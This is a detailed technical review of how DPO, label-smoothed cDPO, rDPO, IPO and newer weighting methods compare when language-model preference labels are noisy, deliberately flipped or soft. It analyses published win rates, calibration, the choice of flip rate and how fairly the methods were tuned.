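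No published study appears to compare the calibration error of σ(m) between DPO and cDPO language models, against either noisy or clean labels. The closest figures come from a small part of the RW-DPO study, in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20% of the labels flipped. They varied how strongly the model had to contradict a label before the method reduced that label's weight. The validation log-loss was 0.615 with a threshold of 0.85 robust standard deviations and 0.773 with a threshold of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by answering 50% every time.

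RW-DPO models in these experiments ranked between 61% and 65% of clean test pairs correctly. A model with that accuracy can get a loss below 0.693 by giving all its rankings the same modest confidence. A loss of 0.773 therefore points to margins that were much too large. Luo and colleagues note that margins grow when the method reduces the weight of labels the model contradicts, since those labels would otherwise keep the margins smaller.

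## How do these losses fare when labels are deliberately flipped?

Researchers test these losses by reversing a known share of the training labels and judging the trained model's answers. In two studies with random flips, cDPO did worse than DPO and rDPO did better. In a third study, where the flips depended on the content of the pair, cDPO usually beat DPO and rDPO's results were mixed.

### Random flips in summaries and dialogue

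In July 2026, Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two datasets: 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries (TL;DR) and 152,124 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, trained for one pass with β = 0.1, and gave cDPO and rDPO the injected flip rate as s. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 test prompts with those of a plain DPO model. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

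Ties were so common that a method could match DPO with a win rate below 50%. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, cDPO won 14% of comparisons, lost 36% and tied the other half. The study's win-score accounts for ties by taking 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means parity with DPO. The last column of the table gives the log-ratio gap that minimizes each loss when the true preference is unanimous and the pair has many labels.

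| Flip rate | Loss | Win-score, TL;DR | Win-score, dialogue | Optimal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | IPO | 0.59 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| 20% | cDPO | 0.78 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| 20% | DPO | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| 20% | rDPO | 1.33 | 1.25 | infinite |
| 30% | IPO | 0.72 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| 30% | cDPO | 0.76 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| 30% | DPO | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 30% | rDPO | 1.41 | 1.33 | infinite |
| 40% | IPO | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
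| 40% | cDPO | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 40% | DPO | 1 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 40% | rDPO | 1.41 | 1.22 | infinite |

With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, losses with larger optimal gaps score higher on both tasks. At 40%, cDPO and IPO have nearly the same gap and nearly the same score. Their deficits are also smaller at 40%, probably because DPO no longer moves far from the reference policy. The share of ties between cDPO and DPO rises from 50% to 63% on TL;DR and from 42% to 64% on dialogue, as expected if both models stay close to where they started.

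The results suggest that cDPO did worse because it held the policy too close to its reference. A lower β would let the policy move further. With 20% of labels flipped, cDPO at β = 0.054 has the same optimal gap for a unanimous preference as DPO at β = 0.1. All the methods used the same β, so the experiment can't show whether smoothing also hurts in other ways.

Smaller updates are a less likely explanation. Qu and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Every pair starts with a smaller weight under cDPO than under DPO, and a larger one under rDPO, but Adam largely cancels constant factors like these. The losses should affect training differently only once the margins have grown.

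With 800 prompts, the sampling error on a win-score is about 0.02, far smaller than the differences between cDPO, DPO and rDPO. This estimate doesn't include variation between training runs, because the study used one random seed.

Methods that give suspicious labels less weight did better still at the lower flip rates. In one variant, Qu and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss on each pair by σ(m), which doesn't require assuming a flip rate. If no gradient flows through this factor, the update has weight σ(m)σ(−m), as it does with ROPO's saturating term alone. The variant scored 1.44 on TL;DR and 1.45 on dialogue at 20% flips, and 1.53 and 1.49 at 30%, all above rDPO. At 40%, it scored 1.37 and 1.20, slightly below rDPO.

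The full method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to set the weights. The network learns from whether the model's preference stays the same after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. PACMR-DPO scored between 1.48 and 1.53 on TL;DR. On dialogue it scored 1.61 at 30% flips but only 1.24 at 40%, where its average weights barely differed between unflipped pairs (0.52) and flipped ones (0.50).

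### The IMDb experiment

The losses ranked in the same order in an earlier, simpler test. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues trained gpt2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, so every true preference was unanimous. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

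| Loss | Mean reward, step 200 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | infinite |
| SLiC (hinge) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.08 if s = 0.4 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Most rewards were close to 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.88 corresponds to about one negative review in eight, and 0.83 to about one in six.

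As in the Llama-2 experiment, losses with larger optimal margins produced better text. cDPO's optimal margin is below DPO's for any positive s, so this part of the ranking doesn't depend on the exact value of s. The task also favours large margins. Every true preference is certain and the goal is to be as positive as possible, so keeping the policy near its reference has little benefit. Overshooting would do more harm if some preferences were nearly even.

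DPO finished ahead of cDPO, but its lead depends on the checkpoint. DPO's mean reward fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400, when cDPO was ahead by 0.10, and recovered to 0.88 by step 600. cDPO's rewards stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout, so smoothing made the run steadier even though it ended lower. rDPO's lead is clearer because its reward was 0.99 at every checkpoint.

### Why smoothing helped a separate reward model

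Chowdhury and colleagues also used the flipped IMDb labels to train a separate reward model, and then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. Here, smoothing the reward-model loss raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased loss that rDPO uses raised it to 0.94. PPO on clean labels reached 0.99.

One possible reason is that a smaller scale matters less in a reward model than in cDPO, where the stopping margin directly limits how far the policy moves. PPO keeps sampling responses and raising the probability of those with high scores. If smoothing halved every score, the best response would still score highest, although the KL penalty would count for more. Smoothing could then improve the ranking of responses without limiting the policy as much.

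Errors in the reward model can also do more harm with PPO, because it searches for responses with high scores. If the reward model has memorized flipped labels, it will give some bad responses very high scores, and PPO will find them. Smoothing keeps the scores from becoming extreme. DPO trains only on the recorded responses, so it would benefit less from this.

The scale of the reward scores can't explain the PPO results on its own, because smoothing shrinks the scores and the unbiased loss enlarges them, yet both beat the ordinary loss. The results could also be due to chance, given how much DPO's reward varied between checkpoints. The published comparison doesn't separate these explanations. A direct test would multiply the smoothed reward model's scores by a constant, run cDPO at a lower β, and measure how well each reward model ranks clean pairs.

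### Flips that depend on the pair

Human mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over a dataset, so Xu and colleagues generated flips with a logistic model based on features of the pair, such as the lengths of the responses. They reversed a label if its predicted flip probability was above 0.8. This concentrates the flips in pairs with similar features, where few correct labels remain to offset them. No single value of s describes this noise, because the rule always flips the labels above the threshold and never flips the rest.

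The experiments used Pythia-1B, trained on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with improved preferred responses. They also used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both trained on UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 judged Pythia's answers, and GPT-4o judged those of the two larger models. The table shows each model's win rate in per cent against the same model before preference training. Ties count as half a win, so 50 means the two were equally good. The figures in brackets are the percentages of clean test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

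| Model and data | Flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 56.4 (58.6) | 66.1 (59.0) | 54.9 (61.7) |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64.4 (51.9) | 67.1 (53.9) | 57.8 (47.7) |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 30.0 (83.5) | 62.3 (82.5) | 53.6 (87.8) |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 26.9 (58.6) | 49.1 (60.9) | 54.1 (56.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 62.9 (73.9) | 64.5 (75.2) | 59.8 (74.0) |
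| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.1 (65.0) | 56.1 (65.7) | 55.9 (64.0) |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 45.8 (71.4) | 47.8 (73.0) | 44.8 (72.0) |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 35.4 (62.1) | 34.6 (63.2) | 36.7 (63.1) |

Xu and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B at flip rates of 10% and 30%, bringing the number of settings with flipped labels to 12. cDPO had a higher win rate than DPO in ten of them, and rDPO did in five. Smoothing helped most on HH_Golden, where cDPO's win rate averaged 24 points above DPO's. With the two larger models, the win rates of cDPO and DPO were never more than 2 points apart, which is about the sampling error for 1,000 prompts.

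Smoothing hardly changed which response the models ranked higher. cDPO's accuracy was within 2.3 points of DPO's in all 12 settings, even where their win rates differed by 30 points. This agrees with the simulations by Luo and colleagues, in which smoothing didn't correct the direction of the fit when label flips depended on features.

The cap may still have limited the damage from learning in the wrong direction. On HH_Golden, DPO's win rate fell from 87% without added flips to 34% with 10% flipped, so training left the model worse than it started. This drop is much larger than the 30% decrease that Xu and colleagues cite from Gao, Alon and Metzler for a 10-point rise in the flip rate. A loss that keeps the policy close to its starting point would prevent some of this harm, but it would also give up some of the benefit when training on noisy labels still helps.

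That explanation is untested and doesn't fit rDPO, which should move the policy further than DPO but also did much better than DPO on HH_Golden, reaching 83% with 10% of labels flipped. The win rates may also reflect qualities other than the preference in the data. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Pythia-1B trained with DPO ranked only 52% of test pairs correctly, but it still won 64% of comparisons, more than with 20% flipped. Longer answers could explain this, since the flips were related to length and AI judges often favour long answers.

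FA-DPO, the study's own method, did better than all three losses in every setting with flips. Its lead was largest on HH_Golden, with win rates between 79% and 89%, but the simulated noise suited the method.

The assumption that labels flip at random also fails when an attacker chooses which ones to reverse. The flips no longer average out over similar pairs, and neither rDPO's correction nor a single smoothing rate accounts for them.

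Flips on hard pairs can also mislead methods that look for wrong labels. When Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with 5% of labels flipped this way, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the others, so the method treated the flipped labels as more reliable. The flip weight was clearly higher on the flipped pairs only when 30% of labels were flipped, at 0.55 against 0.43. The method separated the two groups much better under random flips.

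### PLC-DPO's flip and tie tests

In August 2026, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two further preference datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, with randomly flipped labels. An open reward model from Skywork judged the answers. The table gives the win rate against a DPO model trained on the same flipped data, averaged over three sets of test prompts.

| Method | Nectar, 20% | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, 20% | ORPO-mix, 30% |
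|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 44.4 | 48.1 | 40.2 | 41.5 |
| RE-PO | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| ROPO | 56.5 | 69.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 56.5 | 72.3 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

The first row seems to contradict the results of Qu and colleagues, but the two papers may have tested different losses. Cho and colleagues credit their rDPO baseline to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on separating length from quality, which adds a length penalty to DPO and doesn't address flipped labels. Elsewhere, Cho and colleagues correctly credit the unbiased loss to Chowdhury and colleagues. Until someone checks the training code, the row can't count as evidence against the unbiased loss.

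cDPO isn't in these flip tests. The nearest relative is RE-PO, which begins as cDPO and then estimates which labels are correct. It was close to parity with DPO in three of the four settings.

PLC-DPO and ROPO, which reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the model's predictions, were well ahead when 30% of labels were flipped. Neither had that advantage on clean data. On unflipped Nectar labels, PLC-DPO was level with DPO, and ROPO won only 26% of comparisons.

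A smaller test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, with a DPO model trained on clean labels as the opponent. At flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the win rate of "rDPO" was 49%, 47%, 35% and 27%, and that of PLC-DPO was 67%, 66%, 71% and 62%. Sampling error on 80 prompts is about 5 points, so PLC-DPO's rise at 20% could be noise. The fall for "rDPO" is too large for sampling error to explain, but it is again unclear which method that row reports.

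Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, choosing the preferred response at random. Neither choice is wrong in a tie, so this differs from flipping labels. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO rose from 8.3 points with no added ties to 18.5 points at 30%. At 30%, RE-PO won 51.6% of its comparisons with DPO. The test didn't include cDPO either, although its pull towards a fixed margin is least appropriate for ties.

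When the researchers applied a PLC-DPO model trained on the original data to the set with 30% ties, the flip weight identified the added ties slightly better than the tie weight did. A randomly chosen added tie had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen ordinary pair 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the tie weight. Much of the benefit may therefore come from treating weak labels in general as unreliable rather than from recognizing ties.

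### How noisy are the original labels?

The labels in these datasets contained errors before anyone flipped them, though the published estimates of 20% to 40% often include pairs in which neither response is clearly better. If each label is flipped at random with the same probability ε, no ranking method can agree with more than 1 − ε of the resulting labels in a large sample.

This limit can be calculated from figures reported by Qu and colleagues. They trained a model with DPO on the unaltered labels and measured how often its confident predictions matched those labels. On 28% of the dialogue pairs, the model gave one response at least a 70% chance of being preferred, and its predictions matched 83.6% of the labels. On TL;DR, it was that confident on 45% of pairs and matched 88.1% of the labels. A uniform flip rate would therefore be at most about 16% for the dialogue data and 12% for TL;DR.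 These limits are somewhat too low if the model had already trained on the same pairs.

Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback labels, which limits a uniform flip rate to about 23%. The actual rate depends on how often the reward model is wrong. If its errors are independent of the label errors, a 10% error rate implies a flip rate of 16%, and a 20% error rate implies a flip rate of only 5%. Label errors are even harder to distinguish from reward model errors when the two responses are close in quality.

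Higher estimates can still accurately measure disagreement, or errors concentrated in difficult pairs, but they are poor values for s in a loss that assumes uniform flips.

The injected rate also understates the total because some of the original labels were already wrong. If 16% of the dialogue labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of all labels would bring the total to about 30%, 36% or 43%. In that case, the s that Qu and colleagues gave rDPO was too low, which is the safer direction. Their results don't show what happens when s is too high.

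### Can held-out data determine the assumed rate?

There is little direct evidence on how to choose s. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO with s at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and compared how often each model agreed with held-out labels. The best value was 0.1, which they also used for cDPO. But s has opposite effects in the two losses, so the best value for rDPO may not be the best for cDPO. The effect of varying s in cDPO at a known flip rate appears to be largely untested in language models.

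Held-out accuracy can compare models even when the held-out labels are noisy. If a model ranks a share A of clean pairs correctly, random flips change its measured accuracy to

ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

When the held-out labels are also flipped, measured accuracy still rises with clean accuracy as long as the flip rate is below 50%. The better model therefore still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. Clean accuracies of 75% and 70% fall to 65% and 62% at a flip rate of 20%, and to 55% and 54% at 40%. At 40%, a trainer needs roughly 25 times as many held-out pairs as with clean labels to detect the same difference between models.

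The value of s that gives the best accuracy is not an estimate of ε, because random flips and their correction mainly change the size of the margins, while accuracy depends only on their sign. With unlimited data, a range of values would give the same ranking. With finite data, the most accurate value may be the one that adds the least noise to training, which for rDPO tends to be small. This could explain why 0.1 performed best, but it is untested.

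Log-loss depends on the size of the margins, but on noisy held-out labels it favours DPO over rDPO, as a calibration check does. In the running example, the average log-loss is 0.573 for DPO, 0.594 for cDPO and 0.677 for rDPO. If the model has memorized its training labels, held-out log-loss may favour smoothing, but the s chosen this way would reflect overfitting as well as noise.

Comparing rDPO losses computed with different values of s doesn't work either, because the loss depends on s. For any model with a positive average margin in the labelled direction, raising s lowers the loss.

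The flip rate ε can be estimated from noisy labels only by using pairs whose clean labels are known to be almost unanimous, like the "perfect examples" of Patrini and colleagues. For example, pairs with a true margin of 5 have 99% agreement on clean labels and 80% after 20% of the labels are flipped.

A small set of trusted labels is more useful. With 400 clear-cut pairs, the share of recorded labels that contradict the trusted ones estimates a 20% flip rate to within about 4 percentage points. Qu and colleagues built sets of 256 and 512 pairs by reversing labels that three language models all judged wrong. They used these sets to train a weighting network, not to estimate ε. Requiring all three models to agree would miss some errors, so an estimate from such a set would probably be too low.

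## Do soft targets raise win rates on ordinary preference data?

Label smoothing at a fixed rate has not been shown to raise win rates on data without artificially flipped labels. In most published comparisons, cDPO scores a few points below plain DPO, and in some it matches it. The loss itself may not be the cause, because the researchers put most of their tuning effort into their own methods.

### UltraFeedback in 2026

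The most recent large comparison comes from the August 2026 paper on PLC-DPO. Cho and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, for one pass over UltraFeedback. They judged the models' answers with the same Skywork reward model they used in their flip tests. The table gives win rates in per cent against a DPO model trained on the same data, so 50 means parity.

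| Model | Loss | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Vicuna | Evol-Instruct | Anthropic dialogue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | cDPO | 46.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 55.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 39.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "rDPO" | 50.4 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.6 |
| Phi-2 | cDPO | 49.2 | 48.6 | 45.4 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
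| Phi-2 | "rDPO" | 47.5 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | cDPO | 48.6 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "rDPO" | 47.3 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 46.2 | 43.4 | 48.3 |

cDPO is below 50 in 18 of the 21 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions are on MT-Bench, which has 80 prompts and a standard error of up to 5.6 points. The error is at most 1.8 points on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, so the choice of prompts can't explain deficits of 7 to 9 points there. Even so, smoothing keeps most of the benefit of preference training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no preference training won only 16% of comparisons with DPO on UltraFeedback and 8% on AlpacaEval.

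Differences between training runs are a bigger problem. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared each model with the one from the first seed. The average win rates were 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9% on UltraFeedback and 41.3% on Vicuna. If these averages include a 50% score for the first model against itself, the other two averaged about 46%, 45% and 37%. On these three test sets, reruns of plain DPO therefore lost to the first model by at least as much as cDPO did with Qwen2.5-7B. The first model may have been unusually strong by chance, which would make every other method look worse.

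The main table has one run per method, and its seven columns aren't seven independent tests because each row compares the same two models throughout. cDPO averaged about 46% with three different starting models, which is better evidence, though three is a small sample. The table makes a substantial gain from smoothing unlikely, but it doesn't firmly establish a loss.

The judge affects the size of the differences too. As a check, Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare some of the Qwen2.5-7B answers. PLC-DPO's win rate was 56.8% on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% on Vicuna, compared with 61.4% and 76.9% in the main table. The check didn't include cDPO. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary AlpacaEval 2 scores. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one written by GPT-4, and a length-controlled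 score reduces the judge's bias towards long answers.

### Which loss is "rDPO"?

As in the flip tests, it is unclear whether the "rDPO" rows report the unbiased loss. On HH-Golden, "rDPO" won 78.5% of comparisons with DPO for Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the rows do report the unbiased loss, because Xu and colleagues also found it far ahead of DPO on that data, although they had flipped some of the labels. Readers can check this in the public PLC-DPO code.

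The HH-Golden results also substantially raise the overall average for "rDPO". Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test set, "rDPO" had an average win rate of 55.5%, second only to PLC-DPO's 60.5%. Without the 15 HH-Golden results, its average falls to 47.1%. This wider comparison didn't include cDPO.

PLC-DPO uses soft targets, and it beat DPO on most of the test sets. Much of the gain seems to come from its ability to reverse a label. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 59.0% on four test sets. The average fell to 51.6% when the researchers removed the flip weight, but only to 57.6% when they removed the tie weight. They chose those four test sets because the full method showed the clearest pattern on them. Across all seven test sets, it averaged 54.2%, and it lost to DPO on MT-Bench and Anthropic's dialogues.

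### Soft labels from an AI judge

The 2024 experiments in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gave cDPO more information, because every pair had its own soft label. Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and used the larger PaLM 2-L to supply the labels. For the main experiments they built new pairs, often by pairing a dataset's preferred response with one from PaLM 2-L, so that more labels would fall between 0.5 and 1. They also made two variants of their planning data. "Skewed" drops every pair with a label of 0.8 or more, and "Stairs" has progressively fewer pairs at higher confidence.

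The table gives the percentage of prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to its own.

| Data | Test prompts | DPO | cDPO | Geometric DPO | IPO | Conservative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 1,000 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 1,639 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 1,614 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
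| Plasma Plan | 861 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 861 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 861 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 |

cDPO's deficit is small on the summaries and dialogues but reaches 16 points on the Skewed plans. Against GPT-4's plans it is larger still: on the full planning data, DPO won 66.2% of comparisons and cDPO 35.7%. Two Gemma models, trained on the same plans, showed the same order. With Gemma-7B, DPO won 79.6% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L, cDPO 74.3% and geometric DPO 82.6%.

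Conservative IPO beat IPO by 1.5 points on Harmless, which is about the sampling error of the difference, and by 4.8 points on the Skewed plans. The second result is weak evidence for soft labels, because IPO scored 47.6%, no better than the starting model's 47.7%. IPO had evidently learned almost nothing from that data with those settings.

Furuta and colleagues also tested the losses on the original response pairs, which are closer to the data most trainers have. They relabelled these pairs with PaLM 2-L and compared the trained models with three opponents.

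| Opponent | Summaries, DPO | Summaries, cDPO | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, cDPO | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 22.9 | 23.1 | 84.8 | 83.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Preferred response in the dataset | 63.0 | 65.8 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 76.1 | 77.8 |

Here cDPO is ahead of DPO in five of the nine comparisons, though its lead on Harmless against PaLM 2-L is only 0.06 points. Its largest lead, 2.8 points, is on the summaries, where many labels are close to 0.5 and plain DPO treats near-ties as certain. One would expect a soft label to help there, but the lead is not much larger than the sampling error. Conservative IPO is behind IPO on all three datasets against PaLM 2-L, so its small win on Harmless did not carry over to the original pairs.

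cDPO also came out ahead when Furuta and colleagues trained one model on Helpful and Harmless together. The two datasets conflict, since one rewards detailed answers and the other often rewards a short refusal. cDPO won 72.7% of comparisons on Helpful, against 71.6% for DPO, and 72.4% against 70.3% on Harmless. Furuta and colleagues suggest that soft labels prevented over-optimization. These leads are also close to the sampling error, and each comes from a single training run.

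They also conclude that a wider spread of soft labels aligns models better than labels near certainty. Win rates against PaLM 2-L on Helpful and Harmless were higher with the new pairs. But plain DPO, which ignores the soft labels, also improved, from 66.5% to 75.4% on Harmless, so most of the improvement must come from the new responses. On the summaries, the new pairs made every method worse.

### Anthropic's dialogues with a fixed rate

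Chowdhury and colleagues tested a single smoothing rate on Anthropic's dialogue data with its original labels. They measured how often each trained model's answer beat the preferred answer in the dataset, and reported the improvement in that win rate over the starting model's.

| Loss | gpt2-large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, s = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, s = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

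The order is the same for both models, although Llama-2-13B-chat judged the smaller one and GPT-4 the larger. The random-flip experiments also produced this order.

The size of the differences depends on what "percentage improvement" means. If the figures are percentage points, cDPO trails DPO by 6.6 points on Llama-2-7B. If they are relative to the starting model, and that model won 30% of its comparisons, DPO won 43.7%, cDPO 41.7% and rDPO 45.4%. The judges saw a "representative subset" of the test prompts, but its size isn't stated. With 500 prompts, a difference of 2 points would be within the sampling error.

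Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the order to the size of the updates, which are smallest under cDPO and largest under rDPO. If update size is the whole explanation, a longer run or a higher learning rate might let cDPO catch up, at least until it reaches its stopping margin.

### Fitting preferences and writing well

Furuta and colleagues instead blame the "objective mismatch" between matching preference probabilities, which cDPO does well, and writing good responses. They cite the classification test and the simulation with 100 actions. In the simulation, 500,000 training samples cluster around actions 20 and 70, and cDPO's most likely action falls in the low-reward cluster.

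DPO's advantage in the simulation probably depends on how its labels were chosen. If they had been sampled from the same preference probabilities, DPO's average loss would have equalled the cDPO loss with accurate soft targets, and both methods would have learned the same rewards. The methods differ if the label is always the likelier winner of each pair, because DPO then treats a 55% preference as certain and exaggerates the rewards.

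Lowering β would move the policy towards high rewards without that distortion, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the two clusters are normal distributions of equal width and the reward rises by c per action. Multiplying the data distribution by exp(r/β) then multiplies the odds of the upper cluster over the lower one by

exp(50c/β).

If the reward rises by 1 over the whole range, c is 0.01. The factor is 1.6 at β = 1, the value the simulation implicitly uses, and 148 at β = 0.1. With accurate rewards and β = 0.1, the policy would favour the high-reward cluster unless the data favoured the other cluster by more than 148 to 1.

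There is better evidence for the general claim that a policy can fit preferences more accurately without writing better responses. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a plain DPO run on Anthropic's dialogues in which accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as the policy's KL divergence from its reference grew, while the win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. In a comparable RLHF run, the reward score and the win rate rose together. A loss that limits this divergence might do better late in such a DPO run, so the result doesn't explain why cDPO should do worse than DPO.

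### Was the comparison fair to cDPO?

A weak training signal could instead explain the planning results. At the start of training, both cDPO and geometric DPO give a pair with a soft label of 0.7 less than half the weight that DPO gives it. Furuta and colleagues raised β to 0.3 for geometric DPO to compensate, but kept it at 0.1 for cDPO, the same value they used for DPO.

For cDPO, β also sets the stopping gap, so the better remedy would be a smaller β with a higher learning rate or more steps. At β = 0.1, a pair with a label of 0.7 stops at a gap of 8.5, and no pair in the Skewed data can have a target above 13.9. Neither DPO nor geometric DPO has such a limit. cDPO did worst on the data that gave it the lowest targets, which fits the limit on the gap as well as it fits a mismatch of objectives. DPO's best β on the planning data, 0.1, was also the lowest value that Furuta and colleagues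 tried. Running cDPO at β = 0.03 would help separate the two explanations, because it would more than triple the target gaps without changing the target probabilities.

The IPO results suggest that the size of the cap doesn't explain everything. Furuta and colleagues used β = 1 for IPO on the dialogues, which sets a target gap of only 0.5 by their printed formula, and IPO beat DPO on both datasets. They used β = 0.1 on the plans, which gives a much larger target, and IPO lost by more than 20 points. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would loosen the caps on the dialogues, but it wouldn't explain the poor results on the plans.

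A tight cap doesn't easily explain the UltraFeedback results either. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.01 for every method unless its loss required another scale. They don't give the smoothing rate, but at s = 0.1 the stopping gap would be 220. In the long GPT-2 run on 100 pairs, the gap had widened by only 117 after 1,000 passes, so one pass over UltraFeedback is unlikely to take many pairs to 220. Smoothing would still slow the growth of the margins before they reached that point, and differences between runs may account for the rest of the effect.

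The best β for DPO can't be assumed either. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO's highest win rate with Llama-3-8B was 64.5%, at β = 0.01, and the paper describes DPO as unstable across values of β. Comparing losses at a single shared β can therefore favour one by accident. Tuning each loss separately is feasible, as in the ROPO experiments, where Liang and colleagues searched over the learning rate, β and the assumed label-flip rates of cDPO and rDPO.

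The other studies tuned their methods less evenly. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the assumed rate for rDPO and reused it for cDPO. Cho and colleagues took the baselines' special settings from the original papers and code, but for PLC-DPO they compared three presets and retrained Qwen2.5-7B with 24 variations of the settings. All 24 versions beat DPO, with averages between 52.9% and 64.4%. PLC-DPO's lead therefore doesn't depend on one fortunate choice of settings, but no one ran a similar search for cDPO.

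Checkpoint selection also complicates the comparison. Furuta and colleagues took four late checkpoints from each run, had the AI judge compare their responses with PaLM 2-L's, and kept the best checkpoint. They used the same rule for every loss, but taking the best of four raises the score more for a method whose results fluctuate more. Their significance tests compare geometric averaging with competing methods but don't compare cDPO with DPO, and with one seed per setting, they can't account for variation between training runs.

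PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels and also judged the results. It agreed with human judges on 81.3% of plan comparisons, which is respectable, but a bias present in both its labels and its judgments would go unnoticed. One possible bias is toward longer plans. The judge's instructions asked for complete and informative plans, which may favor longer ones. For two sample goals in the paper, the DPO plans have 6 and 8 steps, the cDPO plans 3 and 6, and the geometric DPO plans 7 and 11. Two examples don't establish an average, but if cDPO plans are generally shorter, length could explain part of cDPO's deficit.

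### Comparisons from other groups

A fully disinterested comparison of DPO and cDPO is hard to find. Each of the three studies above introduced a rival method. Cho and colleagues used both losses only as baselines, so they had little reason to favour DPO over cDPO. Furuta and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues, however, each presented their loss as an improvement on cDPO specifically.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) has the same limitation, but it tested two smoothing rates, s = 0.1 and s = 0.2, when training Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback. It reports that smoothing gave poorer MT-Bench results. Its own method sets a separate soft target for each pair and did better than cDPO. The paper concludes that it helps to soften labels according to the pair, not uniformly.

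*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) provides some support for that view. Its methods use ratings of the two responses as well as the label. In head-to-head tests with Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models, its main method had a high win rate against every other loss, though IPO was a strong baseline with Llama. Unlike a fixed smoothing rate, the ratings add information that the label lacks.

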